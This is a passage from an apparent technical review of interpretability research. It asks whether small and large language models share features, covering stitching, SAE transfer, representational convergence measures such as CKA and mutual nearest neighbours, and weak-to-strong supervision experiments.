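These increases are substantial. A rise from 3.14 to 3.99 means the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by more than half.

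With GPT-2 Small's activations as input, the upper layers of GPT-2 Medium predict almost as well as GPT-2 Small does alone (3.08 against 3.07), so they can't make up for whatever the smaller model's lower layers left out. In the other two model pairs, the combination does worse than the smaller model alone, so the map must lose something as well.

Mapping down from the larger model to the smaller one gives a rough idea of how much their features overlap. It causes 8–17% degradation, but would cause none if the larger model had all of the smaller one's features and the map were perfect. Gemma is the only pair for which mapping up causes much more degradation than mapping down. It has the widest size gap of the three pairs, but its stitch also joins later layers than the other two.

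The last column helps to distinguish the effect of missing information from the effect of having fewer dimensions. It shows the result of a round trip, which compresses the larger model's activations to the smaller model's number of dimensions and then expands them again. For GPT-2, the round trip makes results 1.4% worse, compared with 11% worse when the activations come from the smaller model. The training explicitly rewards good round trips, which favours a low figure. Still, the results suggest that having fewer dimensions is a minor problem compared with the smaller model's activations lacking information the larger model uses, or holding it in a form the map cannot find.

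*Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) found a similar asymmetry at the final layer. Gorbett and Jana mapped one model's final activations into another model's space and used the second model's output layer to answer 100 multiple-choice exam questions. Llama-3-8B answered 58 correctly both on its own and through the output layer of Llama-3.2-1B, which scores only 42 on its own. In the opposite direction, the 1B model scored 36 through the 8B model's output layer. Accuracy therefore depended mainly on which model processed the question. This is weak evidence about individual features, because the output layer only had to distinguish four letters.

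Gorbett and Jana also report that maps between middle layers gave 0% accuracy, and conclude that models are linearly compatible only near the output. This does not contradict the mid-layer stitches that Chen and colleagues trained, because Gorbett and Jana sent the mapped activations straight to the output layer, skipping the layers that would normally process them first.

### Carrying a whole dictionary up

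The same maps can carry an SAE from the smaller model to the larger one. The procedure is to map the larger model's activations down, run the smaller model's SAE on them, and map the reconstruction back up. Because both maps are affine, these steps collapse into a single new SAE for the larger model, with encoder and decoder matrices

$$W^{\mathrm{enc}\prime} = P_\downarrow W^{\mathrm{enc}}, \qquad W^{\mathrm{dec}\prime} = W^{\mathrm{dec}} P_\uparrow$$

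and adjusted biases. Each latent of the smaller model thereby gets a direction in the larger one.

However, the directions carried up from Gemma-2-2B span at most 2,304 of Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 dimensions, no matter how many latents the dictionary has. If the 9B model represents a feature entirely within the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 1,280, no carried latent can detect it or write to it. This *rank limit* restricts which directions are available, but many features can still fit within them because superposition allows features to share dimensions.

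Chen and colleagues measured the fraction of variance in the activations that each SAE failed to explain. When they transferred the Gemma SAE from the 2B model to the 9B model, this fraction rose from 0.21 to 0.42. It rose from 0.11 to 0.39 for GPT-2 and from 0.17 to 0.52 for Pythia. Latents learned on Gemma-2-2B therefore explain 58% of the variance in Gemma-2-9B's activations, which is a lot for a dictionary trained only on the smaller model, although explained variance is a poor measure of how well rare features carry over.

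The rank limit, which the researchers offer as a partial explanation for the poorer fit, can't be the main one for GPT-2. Mapping GPT-2 Medium's activations to the smaller model's space and back without an SAE involves the same limit and raises the loss by only 0.04, whereas adding the carried SAE raises it by 0.96. The smaller model's dictionary fits the larger model's activations poorly, even after the map has translated them.

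A dictionary carried over from a smaller model is a good starting point for training an SAE on a larger one. On Pythia-160M, an SAE that started from the carried dictionary reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than one that started from random values, even including the computation for training the maps used to carry the dictionary over. Its latents also stayed closer to their starting values than those of the randomly initialized SAE. Many of the smaller model's features are evidently useful for describing the larger model. But SAEs with different starting points learn different latents, so this SAE may have kept some inherited latents that training from scratch would not have found.

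All of these experiments transfer features from the smaller model to the larger one, so they provide evidence about coverage. The larger model could have any number of additional features without changing the results for the transferred features.

### Structural and semantic features

To find out which features survive the move, Chen and colleagues gave each latent an *attribution correlation*:

$$r_i = \mathrm{corr}_t\left( f_i^A(t)\, v^A_{i,\,t+1},\;\; f_i^B(t)\, v^B_{i,\,t+1} \right)$$

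Here $f_i^A(t)$ is the latent's activation at token $t$ in the smaller model, $f_i^B(t)$ is the activation of its carried version in the larger one, and $v_{i,\,t+1}$ is the latent's logit weight for the token that actually comes next. The product of activation and logit weight estimates how much the latent helped to predict that token. A high correlation therefore requires the latent to be active in the same places in both models and to push their predictions the same way, so the score combines sharing by activation with sharing by effect. The score doesn't account for what later layers do with the latent.

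The researchers then classified each latent as *structural* or *semantic*. They asked a language model to rewrite each sentence five times, keeping the grammar, punctuation and function words but changing the meaning. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A latent that responds to the last comma in a list is active on both sentences, while one that responds to food is active only on the first. Latents that were active on the original and all five rewrites counted as structural, and the rest as semantic.

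In GPT-2, most structural latents had fairly high attribution correlations. Semantic latents fell into two groups, one that carried over well and one that barely carried over. The pattern was similar in Pythia and Gemma. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, while the part of the space that handles basic language stays much the same.

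This is plausible and consistent with the theory that models learn features in order of use, but the experiment does not test it directly. The semantic latents that failed to carry over belong to the smaller model, so they show that the map works badly for some meanings, not that the larger model has new ones.

Frequency might also explain the whole difference, as Chen and colleagues point out. Structural latents are active more often, and the maps minimise average squared error, so training puts more weight on preserving the directions those latents use. Comparing equally frequent structural and semantic latents would show whether the kind of feature itself matters.

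The sorting is also imprecise. The rewrites keep function words, so a latent that responds only to the word "But" counts as structural. The semantic group contains every latent that failed the test for structure, including one for words ending in "-bility", which concerns the form of a word at least as much as its meaning.

A few latents with known roles in GPT-2 Small at least partly kept those roles when carried over to GPT-2 Medium. Two of them are *entropy features*, which adjust how confident the model is without favouring particular tokens. They write mainly to directions that have almost no direct effect on the output layer, and their carried versions did the same in GPT-2 Medium. Another latent makes an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, attend more to the start of the text, which effectively switches the head off. In GPT-2 Medium, its carried version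 had the same effect on one head but the opposite effect on another, so a feature can keep its old role and also gain a new one.

### Probes and languages

Probes test only whether the same information can be read out of both models. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M for eight classification datasets, using between 1 and 50 SAE latents at a time, and then applied the same probes to Pythia-160M through the stitch. The unchanged probes did much better than probes on random latents on most datasets, but not on those about programming languages and human languages. When the researchers kept the latents carried over from the smaller model but retrained the probe on the larger model's activations, accuracy came close to that of a probe using the larger model's own SAE, even on these two datasets. The carried latents therefore still contained the relevant information, but the probe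 had to weigh them differently.

Steering is a more demanding test, because a direction taken from one model has to change what another model does. For each of 20 European languages, the researchers subtracted a Gemma model's average activations on English text from its average activations on text in that language. They pushed the model's activations along the resulting direction as it answered 163 prompts, none of which asked for a particular language, and counted the answers in the target language. Then they repeated the test with the direction from the other Gemma model. The table shows results for seven of the languages.

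| Language | 2B model, own direction | 2B model, direction from 9B | 9B model, own direction | 9B model, direction from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Transfer worked better for languages that are more common in web text. German directions carried over almost perfectly both ways, and Czech ones hardly at all. The researchers measured how common each language is in OpenWebText. They also trained the maps on OpenWebText, so the training data contained very little Greek or Czech.

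The larger model's own directions are an unreliable baseline for some languages. Its French direction produced French in only 9% of answers, far less often than the direction borrowed from the smaller model, and Italian, Dutch and Portuguese show the same pattern. To calculate the correlation with frequency, Chen and colleagues divided the borrowed direction's success rate by the success rate of the larger model's own direction and capped the result at 1, which hides these cases. They also counted a language as a complete failure of transfer if neither direction worked, as with Latvian in the 9B model. These choices could affect the strength of the correlation, but they don't affect the results for Greek and Czech.

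Steering towards other instructions, such as rules about the format of an answer, carried over less well, especially from the small model to the large one. For these instructions, the researchers took the direction from the last token of a prompt in chat format. They suspect the maps failed because their training data was web text, which contains none of the special tokens that mark up a chat.

### What do larger models do better?

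If larger models have extra features for specific meanings, their predictions should improve most where those meanings matter. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) developed a method, *BEHAVIORBOX*, for finding the kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. They took about 80 million words of text and represented each word by its embedding from a separate model, Longformer, and the probabilities that the two compared models gave it. They then trained an SAE on these vectors and looked for latents whose words were consistently easier for one of the two models to predict.

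In both the Llama 2 and OLMo 2 families, the 13B model was better than the 7B model at predicting text in unusual styles, such as dialect and non-standard spelling. Some older texts spell "would" as "wood", and OLMo-2-13B typically gave this spelling nearly five times the probability that OLMo-2-7B did. The larger OLMo model was also better at predicting the double commas that separate rows in transcribed church registers.

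The smaller models had advantages too, mostly in formatting. Llama-2-7B was better at predicting tabs in stories, and OLMo-2-7B was better at predicting a stock phrase about illustrations in the notes to digitised books. The method found even more differences between Llama and OLMo models of the same size, although their average performance was almost identical. Training data and other design choices can evidently matter more than a twofold difference in size.

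Factual recall improves more steadily with model size than linguistic competence does. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025) tested 23 models from seven families, ranging from 135 million to 32 billion parameters. The logarithm of model size explained 81% of the variance in scores for recalling facts without a source text, but only about half of the variance in scores for linguistic competence. Factual scores also rose about twice as steeply with size as linguistic scores did.

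The linguistic score is an average over vocabulary, grammar and meaning, and the gap between the smallest and largest models is much wider on meaning than on grammar. On grammar, the smallest model scored 79% and the largest, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 83%. On tasks about the meaning of sentences, such as judging whether two questions are equivalent, they scored 41% and 81%. This resembles the split between structural and semantic features. However, the two models come from different families, and the increase is much smaller within some families. For example, Gemma-2-2B scored 50% on meaning and Gemma-2-9B scored 52%. Factual scores also depend on training, since Qwen2.5-32B recalled fewer facts than the smaller OLMo-2-13B.

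Behaviour is only indirect evidence about features, because a model can improve without gaining any. It might represent the same features with less interference, or start using a feature that it previously did not use. A model that already has features for France, capital cities and Paris, for example, does not need a new feature to learn that Paris is the capital of France. It could store the fact in the weights that connect those features. Recalling twice as many facts might therefore require many more parameters but few new features.

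Equal performance doesn't show that two models share features, since both might do well on grammar tests while using different ones. The latents in BehaviorBox don't show whether models share features either, because they describe groups of words in Longformer's embedding space, not anything inside the Llama or OLMo models.

### Could the small model have the missing features after all?

When a large model's feature has no match in a small one, the small model may still represent it, but at another layer, too weakly to detect, or in a form that a linear method cannot read. This happens with some features. Both Gemma models have a direction that makes them write in Greek, since steering each with its own direction produces Greek at least 85% of the time. But when the stitch carries the 2B model's direction into the 9B model, it produces Greek only 4% of the time, so anyone relying on the stitch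 would wrongly conclude that the models don't share the feature.

Many other failures could occur because the two models compute the same feature at different layers. Chen and colleagues joined a single layer of each model, chosen for overall similarity, but a feature that the small model computes late may appear at a much earlier relative depth in the large one. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by searching every layer for a match.

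Weak encoding is a serious problem for any method based on variance. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network trained to compute two properties of its input, one simple and linear, the other complicated and non-linear. The network computed both perfectly on new examples, but the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variance in its last hidden layer and the complicated one for only about 5%. The original experiments, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), showed that a property's share of the variance also depends on its frequency in the training data and the order in which the network learns it.

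SAEs minimise squared error, so they are likely to miss features that account for little variance. A small model may learn a rare feature later than a large model does and represent it more weakly. SAEs with the same number of latents might then find the feature only in the large model, which would make the measured fraction of shared features too low. Stitching is less vulnerable to this error because a linear map can amplify a weak signal in the small model if it predicts a strong one in the large model. But stitching will still neglect features that are weak or rare in the model it maps to.

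The idea that missing features are merely encoded non-linearly has less support. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models each trained on a single language. A small neural network that mapped one model's activations to another's was no better at retrieving the matching text than a simple rotation. The rotation left large errors, but they were spread thinly over many dimensions, with no compact pattern for the network to learn. The paper did not compare model sizes, though, and retrieval may not depend on rare features.

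Two language models could both compute a subtle property and still appear not to share it. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a network can compute a non-linear property in several ways that no linear map can convert into one another. In their comparisons, networks trained only on the same complicated properties sometimes looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on simpler ones.

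Recovering a feature from a small model's activations is weaker evidence that the model has the feature when the decoder is more powerful. The activations contain a good deal of information about the text, and a large enough decoder could use it to work out properties that the small model never computes. With no limit on the decoder, almost any model would count as having almost any feature. A more informative test is whether the small model's own later layers use the property. If the model performs no better than chance on tasks that depend on the property, those layers probably don't use it, even if a decoder can extract it.

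## Do representations converge with scale, and does that mean features are shared?

By some measures, separately trained models represent the same inputs more similarly as they become more capable. This does not show that a small model has most of a much larger model's features, because similarity scores depend mainly on common, strong features. Most of the evidence also comes from comparing models of similar capability with one another, or language models with image models.

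### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, images and sentences are the shadows, and a network that models either well enough ends up modelling the world that produced both.

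The first evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" comes from 78 image models tested on 19 classification tasks. The paper groups the models by how many tasks each one solved and measures how similarly the models within a group represented 1,000 photographs. Models that solved many tasks had much the same representations, while those of models that solved few varied more.

Huh and colleagues then compared language models with image models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the image models' arrangement of the images. But the highest similarity score was only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether this is strong or poor agreement.

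"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect representations to converge as models grow. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Second, if there is a best representation, large models are more likely to find it, whereas two small models that can't reach it may settle on different substitutes. Third, neural networks tend to prefer simple solutions, and if this tendency grows with size, large models should avoid needlessly complicated alternatives.

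*Contravariance Theory* (2026) supports the first argument mathematically by analysing when minimal solutions to hard tasks must align. However, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

### Mutual nearest neighbours and CKA

Two scores dominate this debate. Both compare how two models arrange the same inputs, so neither requires matching individual features.

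*Mutual nearest neighbours* is the average share of an input's $k$ closest neighbours that two models agree on. If $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in model A, the score over $n$ inputs is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\left|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)\right|}{k}$$

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs, near and far. Put model A's activations in the rows of a matrix $X$ and model B's in the rows of $Y$, and subtract each column's average. Then

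$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the features are uncorrelated and have perpendicular directions, this simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the variances that feature $i$ contributes to the two models' activations.

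The sentences "Nadal won", "Nadal wins", "The bank closed" and "The bank closes" differ in topic and tense. A hypothetical Model A represents topic as +2 or −2 and tense as +1 or −1. Model B represents topic as +2 or −2 and ignores tense. Model C represents topic as +1 or −1 and tense as +2 or −2.

In model A, the closest sentence to "Nadal won" is "Nadal wins", at a distance of 2, while "The bank closed" is 4 away. "Nadal wins" is also the closest in model B, but in model C the closest is "The bank closed". Each of the other three sentences is likewise closest to the one on the same topic in models A and B, and to the one in the same tense in model C. For CKA, the variances of topic and tense are 4 and 1 in model A, 4 and 0 in model B, and 1 and 4 in model C.

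| Models | Model A's features that the other model has | Mutual nearest neighbours ($k=1$) | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 of 2 | 1 | 0.97 |
| A and C | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0.47 |

Both scores are almost perfect for the model that lacks one of A's features, and much lower for the model that has both. The scores reflect how strongly the models represent each feature and do not count shared features.

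Huh and colleagues relied mainly on mutual nearest neighbours because CKA showed only a very weak trend. They suggest that CKA is too strict because it also counts differences in how far apart models place unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

### How much of the convergence is chance?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that raw similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. One cause is width, because two unrelated sets of activations partly line up by chance when they have many dimensions and the sample of inputs is small. The chance level of CKA is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs, and this ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8 in the comparison of language and image models.

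The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 40-layer models have 1,600.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle one model's inputs, so that each caption is paired with a random image, and compute the score again. They repeat this many times and take as a threshold $\tau$ the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed. For a score with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

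$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

Suppose a pair of models with a narrow gap scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a pair with a wider gap scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.625. Both calibrated scores are 0.20, so the apparent increase was due to chance. When the reported score is the highest over all layers, each shuffle applies to every layer at once, and the threshold comes from the highest score in each shuffle.

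They applied this to 204 pairs of language and image models, using the original captions and images. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another measure of overall shape, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual nearest neighbours, it stayed at about 0.85. The chance level for that score is only about 1% here, whatever the models' width.

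Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but they find little evidence that overall geometry converges. Models also don't agree on how far apart neighbouring inputs are.

### How fine is the agreement?

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 captions is about 1% of the sample, and *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreement at this level is coarse. In a small collection, a picture of a car and its caption may have the same nearest neighbour because there is only one other car. In a collection of millions, the image model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption that names the same make.

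They tested this by enlarging the collection from 1,024 image-caption pairs to 15 million. Agreement between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, but stayed stable when they set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection. With a collection of 1 million, better language models no longer tended to agree more with the image model at ten neighbours, but they still did at 1%.

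Agreement declines much less between models of the same kind. For pairs such as OpenLLaMA-3B and OpenLLaMA-13B, or two image models, it stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. So the low agreement between language models and image models is a poor guide to how much two language models share.

Captions leave out much of what an image shows, which could explain the disagreement. But when Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words, agreement stopped improving at 100–250 words and stayed lower than the agreement between two image models.

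*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) questions the contrast between local and global similarity. Mutual nearest neighbours only checks which inputs are close, while CKA also depends on how close they are, so the two scores differ in more than the size of the neighbourhood.

To separate these differences, they needed a global measure that ignores distances. They connected all the inputs in each model with a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that joins every point with the smallest total length, and counted the links that appeared in both trees. After calibration, this overlap also rose with capability. Across the same 204 pairs, the overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 with mutual nearest neighbours.

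This is weaker evidence of global convergence than it appears. A minimum spanning tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are nearest-neighbour links. The two measures would be closely related even if the models' representations matched only among close neighbours.

You et al. also gave less weight to neighbours or links whose distances differed between the two models. Under one strict version, only about 6% of the original score remained at either scale. This low figure is unsurprising, because a 1% difference in distance removes almost two-thirds of a link's weight under that rule. The more informative result is that the upward trend with capability flattened as the rule became stricter. Representations seem to converge much more on which inputs are related than on the exact distances between them.

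### A trend with scale and a level at fixed scale

In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 language models, including BERT-style encoders, GPT-2 variants and newer Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and found that they agree much better globally than locally. This appears to contradict Gröger, Wen and Brbić. Wu and Khosla used a version of RSA that compares distances between sentences instead of latents, and restricted it to pairs of sentences that are close together in at least one of the models.

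The correlation was only about 0.10 in the smallest neighbourhoods, which each contained 0.5% of the sentences. It rose to about 0.31 for neighbourhoods of 20%, and to about 0.53 when all pairs counted equally.

The two results are compatible because Gröger, Wen and Brbić measured how agreement *changes* as models become more capable, while Wu and Khosla measured how *high* it is at each scale. An invented example shows how both can hold:

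| | Two weaker models | Two stronger models | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among close neighbours | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Agreement over all pairs | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Only local agreement rises with capability, although global agreement is higher throughout. The studies also differ because one compares language models with image models and checks which items are neighbours, while the other compares language models with one another and checks the order of distances. Distances within a small neighbourhood vary little, so noise may account for some of the low local correlation.

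Wu and Khosla also tested which aspects of a sentence affect the similarity score. They gave one model the original sentences and the other model controlled variations of them. Swapping roles, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", barely affected the score. Changing negation, as in "Nobody is riding the bicycle" and "A person is riding the bicycle", lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18. The score therefore depends partly on negation, but it would probably be just as high for a model that could not tell who advised whom. It was still 0.31 on lists of made-up words, which have hardly any meaning.

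### Similarity without learning

Even models that have learned nothing can get high similarity scores. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models, but 0.864 for versions of the models with random weights. Mutual nearest-neighbour scores were also higher for the random models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435 for the trained ones.

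They conclude that the shared transformer design makes models similar before training, and that training makes them less similar. The initial similarity plausibly arises because an untrained network mixes the words of its input more or less at random, and two random mixtures would still put texts with many words in common close together.

A much smaller experiment had a different result. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared Qwen2-0.5B with the encoder of FLAN-T5, before and after training. In the middle layers, CKA was 0.81–0.82 for the untrained models and about 0.01 for the trained ones. But mutual nearest-neighbour similarity was higher after training, at 0.18–0.30 compared with 0.05–0.06. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low CKA of the trained models to a few extremely large activations that dominate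 the score.

It is therefore unclear whether training increases or decreases the overlap between models' neighbours. The experiments used different models and inputs, and Usama and Chang's result covers far more model pairs. Neither calibrated its CKA scores by permutation. Doing so might change the comparison, because the chance level depends on how evenly variance is spread across dimensions. But both show that a high CKA is not enough to conclude that two models have learned the same features.

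Similarity also did not rise with success on the reasoning problems. Usama and Chang found an average CKA of 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least 10 solved. If models became alike by representing reality correctly, we would expect higher similarity on the problems that more models solved. Usama and Chang did find that pattern in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

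Similarity depended even more on where in the model they measured it. They split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict whether its answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. This suggests that models encode a question in similar ways but differ more in how they produce an answer. Two models could then have features in their earlier layers that activate on the same inputs but have different effects.

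### How scores can rise while the shared fraction falls

The simplified formula for CKA multiplies each feature's variance in one model by its variance in the other, so high-variance features dominate the score. In the network that Lampinen, Chan and colleagues studied, an easy feature had about ten times the variance of an equally useful hard one. If we compared two such networks, the easy feature would contribute about a hundred times as much to the score.

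Suppose a small model has ten features, and two larger models have those ten and some more. One feature, the topic of the text, is much stronger than the rest. It has a variance of 10 in the small model, and every other feature in all three models has a variance of 1. These numbers are invented.

| | Larger model with 20 features | Larger model with 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the topic feature | 5 | 40 |
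| CKA with the small model | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Shared fraction | 50% | 10% |

CKA rises because the topic feature dominates both models. The 90 features that the small model lacks have almost no effect on the score.

With a long tail of rare features, CKA is even less sensitive than weighted overlap. In the earlier example with the flattest distribution of feature use, weighted overlap fell to 56% as the large model's feature count grew without limit. CKA in that example never falls below 0.9999, if each feature's variance is proportional to how often it is active and we ignore interference between features.

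Real models also show this concentration. When Koepke and colleagues compared image and language models on a standard set of labelled photographs, three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. Using only the top three directions of each model gave an RSA score of 0.75, and adding the rest lowered it to 0.55. Each model used the additional directions consistently, so they were not just noise, but the models organised that part of their representations differently.

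Mutual nearest neighbours has a similar limitation, because strong features contribute most to the distances that determine which inputs count as neighbours. It can also miss rare features if the sample of inputs is too small. A feature active in one caption out of 10,000 will probably not appear among 1,024 captions, so it can't affect the score. Rare features are also the ones a small model is most likely to lack.

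*Contravariance Theory* shows that duplicated features and unequal scaling distort CKA and RSA, and that researchers can correct for both. But a corrected score still summarises how two models arrange one sample of inputs, and does not measure how many features the larger model has.

Similarity scores can overstate or understate how many features two models share. In the example with four sentences, models A and C shared every feature and still had a low score. So if similarity fell between a small model and a series of larger ones, that would not prove that the fraction of shared features was falling.

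### Does convergence include the weak model?

Even if strong models do converge, a weak model need not resemble them. Huh and colleagues say that strong models are alike, while weak models differ from one another in how they fall short. Their experiment with 78 image models measured similarity within groups of comparable ability, not between the weakest and the strongest. They also expect a model's capacity to limit how closely it can align with a model that has more information.

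Gröger and colleagues came closer to holding one model fixed while the other grows by comparing video models of four sizes with language models of increasing capability. Neighbour agreement clearly rose with language model capability for the two largest video models, but stayed low for the smaller ones however large the language model was. A weak model can apparently stop similarity from rising as the other model improves, although this experiment compares video with text and does not identify features.

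A similar limit may appear when a fixed image model is compared with increasingly capable language models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not continue the upward trend in similarity when capability was measured by reasoning and knowledge tests. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by text prediction or common-sense sentence completion. The plateau remained with larger versions of the image model.

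Convergence among strong models and a falling fraction of features shared between small and large models could have the same cause. If larger models learn more of a common set of features, as in the nested-set prediction, two large models would share more features than two small ones, while a fixed small model would have a smaller fraction of the larger models' features as they scale.

The evidence for a shared stock of features is only indirect. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing size on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the latents in the SAEs with about 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE, up to about 131,000 latents. This suggests that larger SAEs keep finding many of the same features, but it does not show that larger language models learn the features of smaller ones.

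*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that whether models share a representation is separate from whether people can interpret it. All strong models could converge on a concept that no person has, and a human supervisor might not be able to interpret it.

### Is the shared part the part that matters?

A defender of convergence could accept that the fraction of shared features falls but argue that it is the wrong measure. If the features a small model lacks are rare and weak, the two models may share nearly all the features they use on ordinary text. Scores that favour common, strong features would then measure what we care about, and it would matter little that many other features are unshared.

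Part of this reply has good evidence behind it. Much of the recent criticism concerns agreement between language models and image models, and language models agree with one another far better. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models from different families arranged captions of objects in the same category, such as captions for different pictures of one breed of dog, and found RSA scores of 0.94–0.98. These models therefore agree about quite fine distinctions, at least in descriptions of everyday objects. The 3B and 13B OpenLLaMA models also agree with each other in much larger collections.

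However, in the stitching experiment by Chen, Merullo and colleagues, GPT-2 Medium's upper layers lost their advantage over the smaller model when they were given GPT-2 Small's activations. Those activations lacked something the advantage depends on, which could be extra features or a clearer encoding of the same ones.

To test whether the part a large model shares with a small one is the part that matters, one could remove from the large model's activations everything that a map from the small model can't predict, then measure its performance on each task. If the large model could still write difficult code and solve hard mathematical problems, the shared part would be the part that matters. If it lost those abilities but still handled ordinary text well, that would be true only for ordinary text.

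Wu and Khosla's method of testing negation with controlled pairs of sentences could test other specific distinctions too. It would also work for pairs of contracts that differ in one important clause, or pairs of programs where only one has a security flaw. Researchers could compare one small model with larger and larger ones on such pairs, calibrating the scores at each size. Agreement that held up on these rare but important distinctions would be much stronger evidence for convergence than another high score on general text.

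## Can a weaker supervisor train a model whose features it lacks?

A weak supervisor can sometimes train a stronger model to outperform it, even on tasks that depend on features the supervisor lacks. The stronger model already has those features, so it only has to learn from the labels which ones to use. This works best when the labels correlate with the right feature and the supervisor's mistakes don't correlate with anything else the stronger model represents. Feature overlap can therefore help by making the labels more accurate, but it can also hurt by making the supervisor's mistakes easier for the stronger model to learn.

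### The original experiment

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether people could train models much more capable than themselves. Such models did not exist yet, so they had a small language model supervise a larger one. They fine-tuned the small model, the *supervisor*, on correct labels and had it label new examples. Then they fine-tuned the larger model, the *student*, on those labels, mistakes included. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels to find out how well the student could have done, and called this result the student's *ceiling*.

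Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor exactly has a PGR of 0.

The models shared GPT-4's general architecture and training data, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the effect of a wider gap depended on the task.

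| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 text-classification datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% for narrow gaps | Falls |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Stays low |

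Because PGR is a fraction of the gap, the student can fall further short of its ceiling as the gap grows, even if PGR stays the same. At a PGR of 0.5, the student falls 10 points short if the gap is 20 points, and 20 points short if the gap is 40.

Burns and colleagues improved on these results, though no method worked on every task. One method added a *confidence loss*, a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on text classification from about 25% to nearly 80%. Training a chain of models of increasing size, each supervising the next, helped with chess but made little difference to text classification and none to predicting preferences.

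The researchers' explanation is that the student already represents most of what it needs, so the labels only have to bring this out. One objection is that the student may have seen similar questions with good answers in its original training text. As a partial check, the researchers had AlexNet, an early image classifier, supervise a model that had learned from images without labels. That model still did much better than AlexNet.

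### A PGR of 0.97

The best recent result comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in which nine AI agents searched for better training methods. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a Qwen model with 4 billion, and the task was again to predict which chat reply people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work.

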